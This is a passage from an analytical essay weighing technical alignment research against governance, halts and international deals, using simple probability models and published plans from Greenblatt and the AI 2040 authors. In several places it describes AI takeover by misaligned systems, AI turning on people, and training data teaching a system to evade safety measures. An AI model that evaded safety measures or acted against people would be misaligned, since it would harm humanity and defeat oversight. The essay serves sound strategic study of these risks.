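With T at 90% and G at 30%, a halt is worth almost as much as adoption work, even though researchers will very probably find a method. So it is a mistake to dismiss a halt on the grounds that alignment is technically easy, because success also depends on developers using the solution.

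The value of a halt also depends on whether it is more likely when alignment is hard. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with T at 90%, or hard, with T at 10%, and developers would use any method. A 20% chance of a halt in either case raises P from 50% to 60%. A 40% chance of a halt if alignment is hard, and none if it is easy, raises P to 68%, although the overall chance of a halt is still 20%. Research that showed governments how hard alignment is could therefore be valuable even if it made alignment no easier.

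Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* matched different work to three levels of alignment difficulty. If alignment was easy, the main problems would be misuse and the wider effects of AI on society. If it was of intermediate difficulty, a large research effort could decide the outcome. If it was practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of that and warn others so that they could prevent the development of dangerous systems.

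A later proposal on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a procedure that could produce such evidence. Researchers would test a system for misalignment during training, rewind whenever they found a problem, and try again. If they kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment did not seem tractable.

The 2023 strategy relies on the difficulty distribution, but the value of the warnings also depends on how governments would respond. In the example above, evidence would add nothing to P if governments ignored it, but would add 4.5 points (0.5 × 10 × 0.9) if it raised the chance of a halt in the hard case by ten points.

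### Policies that give researchers more time

A policy can also raise T by delaying dangerous systems, even if it doesn't stop them for good. Suppose a field of today's size would need between 0.1 and 1,000 years to solve alignment, with every tenfold range equally likely. Researchers would then have a 25% chance of finishing within one year and a 50% chance within ten. A policy that gave them ten years instead of one would raise T by 25 percentage points.

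In this model, ten times as many researchers would add the same 25 points to T, but the extra years would help more if some of the work has to happen in sequence. Either way, P rises by less if developers might not use the result. With G at 30% and no chance of a halt, adding 25 points to T adds 7.5 points to P.

A delay helps only if researchers would fail without it and succeed with it, which here means that alignment would take between one and ten years. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with a critic that a proposed deal between the US and China would help only if alignment is hard enough to make the deal necessary but easy enough for researchers to solve before the deal falls apart.

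### Ryan Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt set out five plans, each for a different level of political will. He is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed AI control. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended its own "Plan A", along with several alternatives. Greenblatt is one of its six named authors, but the two documents sometimes use the same letter for different plans. The descriptions of his 2025 plans below come from an AI-generated abstract of his post.

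| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | *AI 2040*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities | The US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | The US slows down by a few months and tries to hold back Chinese AI |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | The US regulates AI only as much as it can while staying ahead of China |
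| D | A small team inside a company gets limited computing power for safety work | Companies race as fast as they can |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None |
| S | None | Governments shut down development |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E, so ending up in Plan A instead of Plan E would cut the risk by 68 percentage points. The benefit of governance work towards Plan A is those 68 points multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of that shift. For example, a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the total risk by 0.68 points.

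The general rule covers technical work too. If plan i has probability pᵢ and its takeover risk is rᵢ, the total risk is the sum of pᵢ × rᵢ over all the plans. For small changes,

change in total risk ≈ Σ(rᵢ × Δpᵢ) + Σ(pᵢ × Δrᵢ).

The terms with Δpᵢ measure the effect of making some plans more likely than others, which is mostly governance work. The terms with Δrᵢ measure the effect of making each plan safer, which is mostly technical work.

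Greenblatt concluded from his probabilities and risk estimates that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' leaders and staff. A hypothetical example shows how this can make sense even though Plan A is much safer. Suppose Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, while Plan D has a 40% chance and carries a 50% risk of takeover. Technical work that helped only in Plan A would cut the total risk by 0.35 percentage points if it removed all of the 7% risk there. Removing a tenth of the risk in Plan D would cut the total by two points.

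Similar reasoning can favour smaller political goals. If the risk under Plan C were 30%, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C would cut the total risk by 0.2 points, while moving it to Plan A would cut the risk by 0.43 points. The smaller change would be the better goal if it were more than about twice as easy to achieve. Persuading one company's leaders to spend a few months' lead on safety is probably more than twice as easy as negotiating an international agreement.

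The 68-point gap may also overstate the effect of political will. Governments might cooperate mainly in worlds where they have had clear warnings and their institutions work well, and those worlds would be safer than average even without a treaty. A campaign that produced an agreement under worse conditions might therefore gain less than 68 points.

Greenblatt and his *AI 2040* coauthor Thomas Larsen have since described in more detail what a company should do under Plan C. It would keep making its AI systems more capable until they could do all the necessary safety research, then pause, use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hand that research over to them. Even assuming a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, they think the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. Researchers would therefore still have a great deal of risk to remove if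 a company adopted Plan C. Greenblatt and Larsen also want the company to use its AI systems to develop ways of verifying international agreements, which would make a better plan more likely.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

Under *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the US and China would slow AI research and check each other's compliance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the proposal would also force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

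The authors put the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks that there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan. He also thinks that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. (His 15% and Greenblatt's 7% describe different plans and different events, so they don't show that anyone has become more pessimistic.)

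If we count the AI systems turning on people as a total catastrophe, Kokotajlo's figures imply that the deal would remove at least 35 points of risk compared with a race. Each point added to the chance of the deal would therefore cut the total risk by at least 0.35 points. Suppose a thousand people worked on the deal and raised its chance from 10% to 12%. They would cut the risk by at least 0.7 points, an average of at least seven microdooms each. The authors' estimate of 5% to 20% is for the chance that the deal happens, and it doesn't show whether a thousand people could raise that chance by two points. The two governments might agree or refuse for reasons that no campaign could affect.

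Kokotajlo thinks the deal would succeed only with a lot of technical progress. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. He thinks success is plausible if they first build trustworthy AI systems about as good as human researchers, then run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed. More technical work now could make that first step more likely. A deal and technical research can therefore each make the other more valuable, just as raising G in the first model makes every point of T worth more.

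The deal might also collapse. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, someone who appears to have worked on the plan put the chance that the deal would dissolve or weaken significantly at about 50%. They gave a covert project only about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. A collapse could be worse than just losing the remaining time, because computing power would have grown during the deal, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100, and a new race would go faster than the original one. To address this, Kokotajlo proposes arranging for the destruction of data centres built after the deal if it breaks down.

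People who expect alignment to take much longer see less value in this plan. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to delay superintelligence for much longer and use the time to make people more intelligent. Another preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power, which they thought could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Someone certain that alignment will take at least 50 years would expect no benefit from a ten-year delay unless people used it to arrange a longer one.

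Much of the work that would make a deal possible is technical. Kokotajlo wants engineers to build devices that let countries verify how other countries use their data centres, and tools that can audit AI systems without exposing private data. He thinks the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. An engineer who is good at this work could do more to raise H or G than to raise T. So people who choose a field by their skills may still have to choose which probability to work on.

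### What other people and AI systems will do

Rohin Shah argues for governance work on the grounds that future AI systems will probably do less of it than of alignment research. He expects them to speed up alignment research along with capabilities, but he told Wiblin in their 2025 interview that governance requires very different skills, so the same systems may be less useful for it. He also suspects that people in governance will be less willing to use AI than researchers are. If he had to change careers, working out how to accelerate governance is one of the two things he would most want to do.

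Shah relies on an estimate of how much effort each field will get without the next person's help. If AI systems raise T from 50% to 80% while G stays at 30%, a point of G becomes worth 0.8 points instead of 0.5, but a point of T is still worth 0.3. Technical work also loses value if AI systems would have done it anyway.

A shortage of AI help could make governance work more labour-intensive as well as more valuable. If officials refuse to use AI, each extra point of G may take many people a long time. The best work might then be to make governments willing and able to use AI well, which is closer to what Shah proposes than adding staff to existing organisations is. He also thinks company safety teams probably have the most influence over the technical steps companies take to make AI systems safe, and he still works on one.

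Some governance work could even lower T. Shah opposes firm long-term safety commitments because researchers keep changing their minds about which methods work. Two or three years before the interview, many of them wanted to include more writing about alignment in AI systems' training data, so that the systems could help with alignment research. By the time of the interview, many preferred to remove it, because it could teach a system to imitate malicious AI or evade safety measures. A company that had committed to the old advice would have had to keep following it. Shah would prefer that experts oversee companies and adapt as the research changes.

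Dickens prefers governance work mainly because he thinks it is more neglected. In his 2025 review, he looked for the best projects for additional people and money, and he gave priority to advocacy, such as briefing policymakers and drafting laws. He argues that technical research gets much more money and that many funders are already looking for neglected research ideas. AI companies also spend money on policy, but he thinks most of it goes to opposing safety regulation. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance work has three researchers for every advocate.

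McAleese's counts of about 600 people in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If all 500 worked on governance and a quarter of them were advocates, there would be 125 advocates. If returns were also logarithmic and doubling either group reduced the risk by the same amount, one more advocate would reduce it 4.8 times as much as one more technical researcher. This advantage would disappear if doubling the advocates reduced the risk only a fifth as much as doubling the researchers.

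Dickens thinks that both technical research and policy will probably fail to prevent extinction, but he is more optimistic about policy. This could be another mistaken comparison of chances of success, but some of his reasons concern what more effort would achieve. He is fairly confident that researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, but less sure how much work it would take to pass good regulations. If he is right, extra policy work is more likely to make the difference than extra technical work. He also points out that AI regulation is popular with the public, and that a California safety bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it.

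The bill is reasonable evidence that a little more work could get a state law passed. It is much weaker evidence that a little more work could pass a law strong enough to prevent extinction, the kind Dickens thinks advocates should try to draft. He admits that he has no background in policy and spent only three months on the review.

Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens believes much past advocacy did harm because it told people how important AI would be, which encouraged them to build it. He expects advocates who focus on the risks to do better. His research found that peaceful protests increased public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he has no direct evidence for this. If advocacy had a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit would fall by 60%. Even if technical research had no chance of backfiring,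 one more advocate in the example above would still reduce the risk from AI about twice as much as one more technical researcher, instead of 4.8 times as much.
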